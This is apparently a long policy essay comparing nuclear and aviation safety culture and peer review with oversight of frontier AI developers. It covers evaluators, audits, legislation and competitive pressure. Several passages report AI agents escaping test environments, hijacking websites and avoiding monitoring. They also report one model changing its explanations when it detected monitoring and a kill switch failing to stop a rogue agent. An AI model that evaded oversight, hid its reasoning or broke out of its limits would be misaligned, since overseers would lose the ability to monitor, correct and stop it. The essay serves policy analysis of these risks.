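The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, so a proper culture assessment would begin at level 3, above anything it recommends for the near term. That is hard to justify on practical grounds. Level 3 is difficult because it requires complete access to models and continuous monitoring of computing power, and a culture assessment needs neither. Three NRC staff carried one out at Palisades in under seven weeks. An auditor who is already interviewing people in four departments for level 2 could add one at modest cost.

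The proposal itself gives a reason to assess culture near the start. It says that a habit of cutting corners, if it comes up in interviews, may be a clue to gaps in technical safeguards, and that information about governance indicates how far to trust the company's other information. One objection is that a hurried assessment could falsely reassure people, as the FAA's acceptance of Boeing's system may have done. Another is that today's AI evaluators mostly test models and would need to hire people who know how to interview a workforce. The proposal acknowledges that existing outside assessments pay comparatively little attention to safety culture.

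The law is moving towards audits, though mostly of paperwork. Illinois's annual audits, due from 2028, will check compliance, and Boeing's procedures would have done well in such an audit. An Illinois auditor could still reasonably ask a sample of staff whether they would use an anonymous reporting channel, if the company's safety framework promises one. A 2025 California bill, AB 1405, proposed a state register where AI auditors would enrol and the public could report their misconduct. A register would help outsiders identify auditors, but not judge how well they interview people.

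Auditors also need independence from the company that pays them. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no shares in the companies they audit, and want payment never to depend on the result. They also want to replace the practice of companies choosing and paying their own auditors, and hoped for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. The auditors promised under the White House accord are due by the same date, and the signatories have said little about who will set the terms.

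The Future of Life Institute graded seven AI developers on 33 indicators in its July 2025 scorecard, and none scored above a C+. Graders rely on public documents and what companies choose to disclose, so they can spot a missing policy more easily than they can judge whether an existing one works. By 2022 Boeing had a reporting portal, a chief safety officer and an ombudsperson for ODA unit members, and it would probably have scored respectably on a similar assessment.

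Anonymous staff surveys like those the EU's Code of Practice suggests would be more informative, but no frontier developer appears to have published the results of one. The companies are willing to survey staff for other purposes. In 2026, Anthropic asked a small group of employees whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model could replace a junior researcher, and published the answers as evidence about the model's abilities.

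An assessor at an AI developer would need three things that outsiders mostly lack.

**Access to staff.** The assessor's random sample should include contractors, and the company should give everyone chosen a written release from any confidentiality terms that would stop them answering. Company lawyers should not brief them beforehand. The assessor should also observe some meetings about whether to launch a model and read the messages staff exchanged before them, because seeing how decisions are made matters as much as hearing about them.

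**Anonymity in small teams.** Surveys of small teams are unreliable as well as hard to keep anonymous. The nuclear survey's published figures imply that only about 6% of the variation in individual scores came from differences between plants, and the rest from differences among people at the same plant. A site therefore needs around 40 responses before its average is reliable by the usual standard (0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1). Ten responses give a reliability of less than 0.4. AI developers may differ from one another more than nuclear plants do, in which case fewer responses would be enough. But a survey score for a ten-person safety team would still be mostly noise and might reveal who gave the low marks. Assessors should survey the whole company, rely on interviews for small teams, and withhold written comments from the company, since a developer of language models is unusually well equipped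 to guess who wrote them.

Morrow and colleagues could compare 63 sites. With only six developers, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant, so comparing companies with each other will prove little for years. Tracking each company over time is more promising, provided that assessors ask the same questions each time and begin before anyone's bonus depends on the answers. They would have to separate long-serving staff from newcomers, because a fast-growing company's average score can change simply because new people have joined. They would also need a consistent record of safety outcomes to compare with the scores. American reactor operators have counted unplanned shutdowns in the same way for decades, but AI developers don't yet have a common definition of a near miss.

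## Peer review within an industry: nuclear operators, airlines and AI developers

American reactor operators can compare their failures with one another partly because they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body in Atlanta, to inspect them. INPO sends experienced nuclear staff to every American plant and reports their findings to the company's chief executive. Airlines pool their flight data under a looser arrangement. AI developers promised in September 2026 to let outsiders examine their work, and by early December they had kept part of that promise.

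### Why the operators founded INPO

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Cooling water escaped, but an instrument seemed to show that the system had too much of it, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. They noticed the mistake in time, and the reactor was at low power, so nothing worse happened. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged his company to warn its other customers. The company had not done so by 28 March 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

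The accident was costly for companies that had nothing to do with it. Other Babcock & Wilcox reactors had to shut down for changes, the NRC issued no new operating licences for nearly a year, and every plant had to pay for new safety measures. The utilities opened INPO that December, after a presidential commission on the accident had also told them to set and police their own standards. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* likewise attributes the utilities' commitment to their recognition that the actions of any one company affected them all. The utilities oversee INPO but gave it authority to press individual members to change.

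### How a review works

Roughly every two years, a team of about twenty INPO employees and staff on loan from other plants spends two weeks at a nuclear plant. They watch control room shifts, follow maintenance jobs and compare what they see with written criteria that INPO's members helped to develop. The borrowed staff also take ideas back to their own plants, so lessons from one plant can reach others.

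INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It gives the rating to the company but does not publish it. At an annual meeting, INPO's head goes through the ratings in front of the industry's chief executives. Few of them could judge a technical report on a valve, but they all understand a low rating. The chief executive of the lowest-rated plant also faces peers whose own plants would suffer if it had an accident.

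Operators also face financial pressure. They jointly own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures their plants against damage. The insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if an accident's damage to the public exceeds the plant's own liability insurance, every reactor owner in the country has to help pay. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor.

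At Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, INPO helped to force out the leaders of a large utility, but only after the NRC had closed their plant. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. The following January, INPO's president told the owner, Philadelphia Electric, that its corporate culture needed major changes, and the company's two top executives soon left.

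### "Hostages of each other"

Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gave the standard explanation of why peer review works among nuclear operators. After Three Mile Island, each utility's future depended on the worst-run plant in the country, so utilities were willing to give up some independence in return for influence over that plant. Many of the people who ran the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had served in the nuclear navy and brought its strict professional standards. Rees calls the result "communitarian regulation", in which companies answer to a community of peers as well as to the state. He also thought INPO needed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because a company that ignored its peers then had to face the regulator.

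The record partly supports him. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and less than one a year by the late 1990s. But the NRC was tightening its own rules over the same period, and every American operator belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison. INPO's reviews also did not catch the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

Most utilities in 1979 were local monopolies, so a company in Georgia lost no customers by helping one in Ohio. Many states opened their electricity markets to competition from the late 1990s, which could have ended the cooperation. However, the economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not deteriorate at plants sold into the competitive market. Peer review can apparently survive competition once it is well established, but it is harder to know whether it could have started among competitors.

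INPO's secrecy encourages companies to be candid, but it also prevents outsiders from checking INPO's judgement, and people who live near a reactor do not learn its rating. A campaign group sought INPO reports that the NRC held, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the agency could withhold them because the utilities had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally make them public.

### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

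After Chernobyl, operators elsewhere realised that an accident in one country could turn the public against reactors in another. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. Its peer review programme began in 1991 and drew on INPO's experience, according to *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process*. The paper also proposes improvements, such as agreed performance norms and a self-assessment before each visit.

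WANO is weaker than INPO because its members answer to dozens of different regulators and have no common insurer. Peer reviewers will also usually miss a danger that the whole industry has agreed not to examine. TEPCO, which operated Fukushima Daiichi, was a WANO member, but WANO's reviewers concentrated on how a plant was run, and checking whether its sea wall was high enough was not part of their job. After the Fukushima accident, the members agreed to more frequent reviews that would also cover emergency preparedness and some aspects of design.

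### Pooled data in aviation

In 1996 two airliners crashed after taking off from Miami and New York, killing 340 people. A White House commission then called for cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. The FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to meet this goal. The team studied past accidents, estimated how much risk each possible remedy would remove, and asked its members to adopt the best ones voluntarily, including equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground.

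Since 2007 the team has also had access to pooled flight recordings and staff reports from many airlines. MITRE, a non-profit, holds the data and removes identifying details. An airline can compare itself with the industry average but cannot see a competitor's records, and the FAA has agreed not to use the data to punish anyone. Pooling is useful because airlines fly the same aircraft into the same airports, so if one crew has trouble with an approach, others probably will too. The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) credits this sharing, and a decision not to compete on safety, with much of the industry's improvement.

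The FAA says that the risk of dying on a commercial flight in the United States fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The team deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much. The FAA made the ground-warning equipment compulsory, so airlines would have had to install it anyway. Newer aircraft were replacing older ones, and flying became safer in other rich countries too. Fatal crashes are so rare that one can change the figure considerably. In February 2009, just after the period ended, a crash near Buffalo killed 50 people.

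### The Frontier Model Forum and its proposed successor

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power to argue that voluntary bodies can do important work on AI safety. Such bodies can use developers' expertise and money without burdening them excessively. The paper makes five recommendations to industry consortia and two to national regulators, so it does not rely on companies alone.

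One consortium it considers is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum publishes guidance on safety practices and supports research. Under a 2025 agreement, members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

The Frontier Model Forum's best-documented exchange of information protects its members' business as much as the public. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies use the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. This shows that rivals can share sensitive information when they face a common threat, but not that any of them would admit its own failures to the others. The Forum also does not inspect or rate its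 members.

Anthropic and OpenAI came closer to peer review in August 2025, when they tested each other's publicly available models and published the results. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models were aligned as well as its own or better, while two others showed worrying behaviour, especially when users tried to misuse them. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models were relatively weak against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. These tests examined finished models, whereas an INPO team examines how people work.

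Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which could start by early 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). SAFA would support testing before release, set rules for incident reports, accredit auditors and specify how developers should carry out their voluntary promises, according to 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The planners have not decided whether it would test models itself. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside its first round of assessments, and some people in the industry fear it will become a barrier to smaller competitors.

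Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that SAFA is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that polices American stockbrokers. But brokers who deal with the public must by law join such a body, and a federal agency supervises it. SAFA would have neither compulsory membership nor federal supervision, although the companies had first asked for federal oversight.

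### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. These embedded evaluators could do some of the same work as INPO's reviewers, although INPO's reviewers come largely from the industry and the evaluators are outsiders.

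Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits, which would use their own money.

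The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on who controls the findings. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew would decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts only confidential information and that evaluators may disclose any major redactions.

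On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- METR will run two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results).
- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
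- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish what it finds.

This is valuable work, but the assessors have far less freedom than employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule would discourage contact from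 the people whom NRC inspectors try to reach by picking names at random.

OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also cover dispute resolution and conflicts of interest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, rightly welcomed the choice of assessors and rightly concluded that the scheme does not meet Altman's promise. None of the four is assigned to find out how OpenAI's managers treat a person who wants to delay a launch.

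The evaluators also lack time and agreed methods. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, a total of 18 working days, compared with about 200 for an INPO team of twenty. The researchers had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, whose work one of them described as often wrong or overconfident. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to learn much from test results about a model's behaviour outside the test. INPO, by contrast, began with people who broadly agreed on what a well-run reactor looked like.

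### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September calls for four layers of protection at each signatory, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Technical controls monitor the models, an internal team checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent board committee receives the reports. This resembles the way companies audit their accounts, and it at least gives directors a way to learn about problems.

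The text does not say who counts as an auditor. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it names no common auditor or testing method. Desai (2026) adds in *Schellman CEO* that it does not define independence or say how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the text does omit these points.

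| Promise | Done by early December 2026 | Not yet done |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: evaluators with employee-level access | Named Faculty as the first | Had not settled access and reporting terms when it named Faculty |
| OpenAI: the same | Signed agreements with four organisations | Access falls short of an employee's |
| Accord: external auditor | Signatories accepted a deadline of 31 December | No common definition of an auditor |
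| Accord: internal controls | Signatories agreed to announce a process by 31 December | Minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 |
| Accord: board committee | Signatories set a target of 31 January 2027 for a first meeting | The meetings themselves |

CNA reported that the White House set the deadlines at its 3 December meeting with the companies. OpenAI counts its four assessors towards its commitments under the accord. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed a declaration in Paris in November or December, in which ten companies accepted some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that nobody had explained how to enforce it.

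### Would one developer's accident hurt its rivals?

A customer who loses confidence in OpenAI can switch to Anthropic the same day, so an accident at one developer may benefit its rivals. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents names OpenAI, and competitors do not have to pay for its mistakes. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to answer for its own products.

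Regulation, however, gives AI developers a shared interest in safety. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation covers the whole industry. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that in November, following dozens of incidents, Governor Gavin Newsom's advisers proposed state safety standards, compulsory independent testing and emergency shutdown powers that would apply to all developers. These are only recommendations. AI companies know that a severe accident would probably bring much stricter rules, but nuclear utilities had already seen the NRC stop issuing licences.

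Governments could also create this shared risk deliberately, as the Price-Anderson Act did. In an essay on insurance, aashishreddy explains that once a possible accident would cost more than a company owns, spending more on safety no longer reduces the company's own expected losses. Such schemes address this problem. If every developer had to contribute to a common fund after a disaster, each would have a reason to ask about the others' precautions. Insurers would first need some idea of the odds, and there is no history of AI disasters to base an estimate on.

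### Antitrust law and trade secrets

American antitrust law is a smaller obstacle to sharing safety information than companies sometimes suggest. It does not generally prevent competitors from telling each other about accidents, and in 2015 Congress explicitly protected companies that exchange information on cyber threats. Agreements that limit competition face much stricter treatment. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, rejecting the argument that the ban protected public safety. A shared database of escaped AI agents would therefore probably be lawful, while a private pact to delay new models would be legally risky. Congress could remove much of the doubt by putting a government agency in charge of the scheme.

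Secrecy is a harder problem. Nuclear utilities with similar reactors have few technical secrets from each other, but an AI developer's training methods are a large part of its value. According to Reuters, the companies fear that evaluators will take this knowledge to rivals. The safeguards under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. INPO's visiting staff are at their best when they notice that one plant has already solved another's problem, and the second safeguard would make this harder for AI evaluators.

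Aviation offers a better precedent here. A trusted non-profit could collect the near-miss reports that Kolt and colleagues want developers to share, remove the details of how each model was trained, and tell every developer which kinds of test environment keep failing. The industry is so small that the reports would not be truly anonymous, but a company that was recognised would be embarrassed without having revealed how to build its model.

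### Who stands behind the reviewers?

INPO needed the NRC at Peach Bottom, and the accord has no equivalent regulator. If an evaluator finds a serious fault at an American developer and the board does not act on it, the evaluator can publish only what the contract allows. RAND examined seven American security compliance regimes, including the nuclear one, and doubted whether voluntary commitments were adequate while companies face competitive pressure. It also warned that overly strict requirements could shut out small firms and slow innovation.

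The federal government can already block a model through export controls, but nothing ties that power to an evaluator's findings. According to 李, the White House considered a joint public-private regulator until Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it, and then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. Nuclear utilities began setting their own standards in a similar way in 1979, but the NRC already had the power to shut down their plants.

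California may get there sooner. Newsom has signed AB 1405, which creates the register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI models. His advisers' proposals would add the compulsory testing and the shutdown order. In its lawsuit, the state also accuses OpenAI of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If the case goes to trial, a court may examine that culture more closely than any assessor OpenAI chooses can.

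## Does the case for applying these practices to AI developers hold?

Like California, David Robinson blames OpenAI's culture. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches, had resigned by early October 2026, and wrote in *The Atlantic* that its "culture is broken". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is 'Broken'* reports that he wants AI developers to work more like "nuclear-power plants or busy airports" and to hire safety experts from such industries. In WBOI's radio interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he described an airline mechanic who ticks the wrong box after a bad night's sleep. Other checks at an airport catch the mistake, and he thought government could make that kind of redundancy "an expectation" for AI.

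The argument behind proposals like his has three premises:

1. An organisation's culture affects how often it has serious accidents.
2. A regulator can improve that culture from outside.
3. The conditions that made this possible in nuclear power and aviation exist at AI developers, or governments can create them.

The conclusion is that regulators should apply the practices to AI developers.

### Does culture affect how often serious accidents happen?

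*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) makes a well-known case for bringing safety culture into AI. It starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument in *Normal Accidents* that complex systems will always have some accidents, because nobody can foresee every way in which the parts interact. Yet some reactors, aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres avoid catastrophe for decades. Researchers have found that staff at these "high reliability organisations" report their mistakes, study near misses and plan for the worst case even when it seems unlikely. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI developers need these habits even more, because engineers understand reactors well and nobody fully understands how a large AI model works.

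One example comes from OpenAI, where researchers cleaning up code accidentally flipped the sign of the reward used to train a model, so the training encouraged what it should have discouraged. Overnight the model began producing hateful and sexually explicit text, and nobody stopped the run. A good safety culture might not have prevented the mistake, but it might have ensured that someone was monitoring the run.

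The paper argues that culture prevents accidents but does not measure the effect. Research on high reliability organisations began with places that had already avoided disaster, so it cannot show how many others had the same habits and failed. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the American nuclear weapons command, which had strict discipline and strong reasons to be careful. He found a long series of close calls and concluded that Perrow's pessimism about preventing accidents fitted the record better than the high reliability view.

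Hendrycks and colleagues also cite Challenger and Chernobyl to show that organisations can fail without competitive pressure. But the Chernobyl plant had delayed its test to keep factories supplied with power, and NASA was trying to keep up its pace of launches, as the paper notes. Production pressure can come from a plan or a minister as well as from a competitor, so ending the race between AI companies would not remove it.

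The best measurements come from the survey of American reactors, which found only a modest link between safety culture and safety performance and covered no meltdowns. The premise that a stronger safety culture prevents failures is well supported for everyday failures and plausible for disasters. This evidence is enough to justify cheap measures but not, by itself, expensive ones.

### Can a regulator improve culture from outside?

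The best evidence that regulation can improve safety culture comes from Millstone and Davis-Besse, where the NRC kept reactors shut until the owners had dealt with problems in their safety culture, though both companies also changed a great deal else. The evidence against this comes from Boeing, where the FAA accepted a safety management system that many employees did not understand.

Critics on AI safety researchers' online forums expect most imported practices to become empty ritual. They argue that checklists work in aviation because engineers understand aircraft well enough to know which items to include, and that nobody understands AI research that well. A developer that had to adopt a checklist would therefore fill it with whatever is easy to check. Staff would soon notice that skipping an item has no consequences and get used to doing it, so the safety programme itself would cause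 normalization of deviance. Meanwhile, outsiders would believe that the company was being careful.

The same critics make exceptions for just culture and for training junior aircrew to challenge a captain who is making a mistake. Kroll and colleagues similarly describe culture as a kind of permission that lets a junior pilot override a senior one when safety requires it.

Safety culture among AI developers already shows signs of ritual. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers' published safety policies, and one of its criteria is a strong risk culture. It gave one developer 75% on this criterion, quoting the company's own sentences about building risk awareness into daily work and holding open dialogue on ethics, so the score measures what the company wrote. Hendrycks and colleagues use "safetywashing" for the general problem of organisations exaggerating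 their commitment to safety.

Ritual compliance is also a problem inside the nuclear industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research on Japan before Fukushima which found that the system encouraged "automated decision making" and the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts, despite formal compliance.

The best reply to the forum critics is to choose practices that work even if nobody at the company believes in them, such as a ban on retaliation and interviews with randomly chosen staff. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to ask whether a company actively looks for hidden weaknesses before they cause harm. An auditor can test this by asking for examples of problems that the company found and fixed before anyone outside knew of them. If the company has no examples, either it had no such problems or its search for them is only a formality.

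The time it takes to improve safety is a harder problem. One hospital group in Iowa reported cutting its serious safety events to zero, but only after about nine years. Millstone needed more than two years with its reactors shut. AI developers release several models a year, so a regulator cannot expect to transform a company before its next launch. But it can remove specific obstacles much faster. OpenAI dropped its threat to departing employees' equity soon after the press reported it.

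The premise holds in a weaker form. Regulators have made it safer for staff to speak up and riskier for managers to ignore them, but there is little evidence that regulators can make people care about safety.

### Known hazards and a safe state

David Manheim, who works on the risks of advanced AI, argued in a 2023 preprint, *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*, that most other safety measures depend on a safety culture. Without one, he argued, audits and standards turn into box-ticking, much as car makers cheated on emissions tests. He also thought such a culture would be hard to build in AI, because it usually needs agreement about the risks, which the field lacks, and because the field had taken its norms from universities and start-ups, where few people expect their work to hurt anyone.

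Reactor operators agree that the main risk is the fuel overheating and releasing radioactive material. They also agree on a safe state, in which the chain reaction has stopped and water is cooling the fuel. Reaching that state can be difficult. At Fukushima, the reactors shut down as designed, but the fuel kept producing heat, and three cores melted when the cooling failed. An aircraft has a simpler safe state, which is being parked on the ground.

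A developer can switch off its own copies of a model, but this does not help if someone has stolen the weights or if an agent has already broken into another company's computers. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson's complaints included a recent case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent.

The hazards are harder to list too. Hendrycks and colleagues point to KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people do. Researchers found a flaw in it that let amateurs beat it consistently. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes a worse difficulty. In OpenAI's tests of whether GPT-6 Astra could evade oversight, the model began to detect when it was being monitored and changed its explanations accordingly. Plant staff might also behave differently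 during an inspection, but equipment such as pumps does not.

The gap between the nuclear industry's knowledge of its hazards and AI developers' is smaller than it looks, because the nuclear industry also learned some of its hazards late. The Chernobyl operators did not know that inserting the control rods could increase the reactor's power. AI developers, meanwhile, now know very well that agents get out of test environments. A regulator could define a safe state for testing agents without any theory of how models think. The agent would have no route to the internet, and a person would be able to stop it at any time. But nobody can yet define a safe state for a model that hides what it is trying to do.

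### Small failures to learn from

Nuclear plants and airlines learn mostly from events that hurt nobody, through condition reports, minor inspection findings and the reports that pilots send to NASA.

Manheim worried in 2023 that companies could not build routines around most AI risks because they were rare or lay in the future. Runaway agents are no longer a rare or future risk. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including attempts to escape test environments, hijack websites and avoid monitoring. Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape in 1.5% of test runs. At that rate, 10,000 runs would produce about 150 attempts to study.

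Hendrycks and colleagues describe an ideal future in which AI developers have very few small failures, and take this as the sign of a strong safety culture. An NRC inspector who saw few reported failures would first want to know whether staff were afraid to report them.

Small failures teach people about large ones only when both have the same causes, so an AI company could become very good at containing agents while learning nothing about whether its model would help a terrorist. The lessons may also go out of date. Airlines fly the same aircraft for decades, so a fault found today can still matter in 2040, whereas a developer may retire a model within a year. Lessons about test environments should last longer, because the next model will probably be tested in a similar one.

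Robinson makes a more fundamental objection to OpenAI's "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems, finding the problems and improving the safeguards. He wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as adding that the failures grow in scale as systems become more capable. Developers can learn from failures this way only while the failures are small enough to survive.

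### Staff who share the danger

Manheim thought that people pay more attention to a risk when it can hurt them personally. Pilots usually die in the fatal crashes they cause, and about thirty plant workers and firefighters died within months of the Chernobyl accident. Manheim thought AI developers lack this motivation because the harm falls mostly on others.

Many people who keep aviation and nuclear power safe are not in danger either. Air traffic controllers and mechanics stay on the ground, and the designers of the RBMK reactors worked far from them. Some of these people have let the public down, but others work carefully throughout their careers. Sharing the danger probably helps, but it cannot be essential.

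Employees at AI developers are in as much danger as everyone else if their company loses control of a powerful model. But many of them hold shares that gain value with each successful launch, so an employee who delays a launch for safety reasons may be acting against their own financial interests. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation near $2 trillion, and says the company's draft prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

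Law can supply some of the missing exposure. The NRC barred an engineer from licensed work after Davis-Besse. Kierans and colleagues point out that American courts can find a company negligent even if it followed the custom of its industry. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat's owner at fault for not fitting a working radio receiver, although few tugs carried one. An AI developer might therefore be unable to defend a careless test by showing that its rivals test the same way.

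*Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a proposed framework that would require executives to certify safety and compliance every quarter, under penalty of perjury.

### A licence to lose

The EU's AI Office can withdraw a model in Europe, but no American authority has the kind of legal power over AI developers that the NRC has over reactors or the FAA has over airlines.

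Congress could create such a power, and several members want to. Jayapal's charter, which companies would have to renew every ten years, is in effect a licence to operate, but it is still an outline and does not define "AI company". The AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in July 2026, is further along. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, compared with the roughly $1 million a reactor owner would lose in a day's sales.

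The politics are uncertain. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono expects that any law will have to satisfy an administration that prefers light regulation.

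A licence would also have to cover companies' internal testing and use of models, which a power to stop releases would not reach. A reactor's licence governs what happens inside the plant every day. Several of the AI proposals focus on model releases, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. The Kill Switch Act covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents that happen outside structured testing, so it might not have applied to the breach, which came to light two days before the bill was introduced. Kierans and colleagues warn that companies may use their most advanced models internally for long periods without regulators being able to see them.

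### Competition

American utilities were mostly local monopolies when they founded INPO. Airlines compete fiercely on fares and routes, yet aviation is still very safe, so limited competition cannot be a strict requirement for safety. Airlines stay safe while competing because the same rules bind all of them and their customers can see a crash. Aircraft manufacturers have found this harder. Boeing hurried to launch the 737 MAX in 2011 under pressure from Airbus's more efficient A320neo.

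AI developers are under heavier competitive pressure than nuclear and aviation companies. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes Robinson's description of a company that "springs from one launch to the next". Mozilla estimated in September that models with freely available weights were about four months behind the best closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware. A company that paused for four months might find its customers using a free equivalent.

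In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for more capable models. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops and the others do not, the least careful company ends up in front. But this means Anthropic gave up the pledge under the same competitive pressure the pledge was supposed to withstand.

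Several companies nonetheless stopped work within months, and OpenAI stopped more than anyone.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, as Axios reported on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks, according to its post of 31 August |
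| OpenAI | Most other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | From late September, until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters relayed |

GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI gave up a launch in the same month that Anthropic released Opus 5.5, so restraint is possible despite competition.

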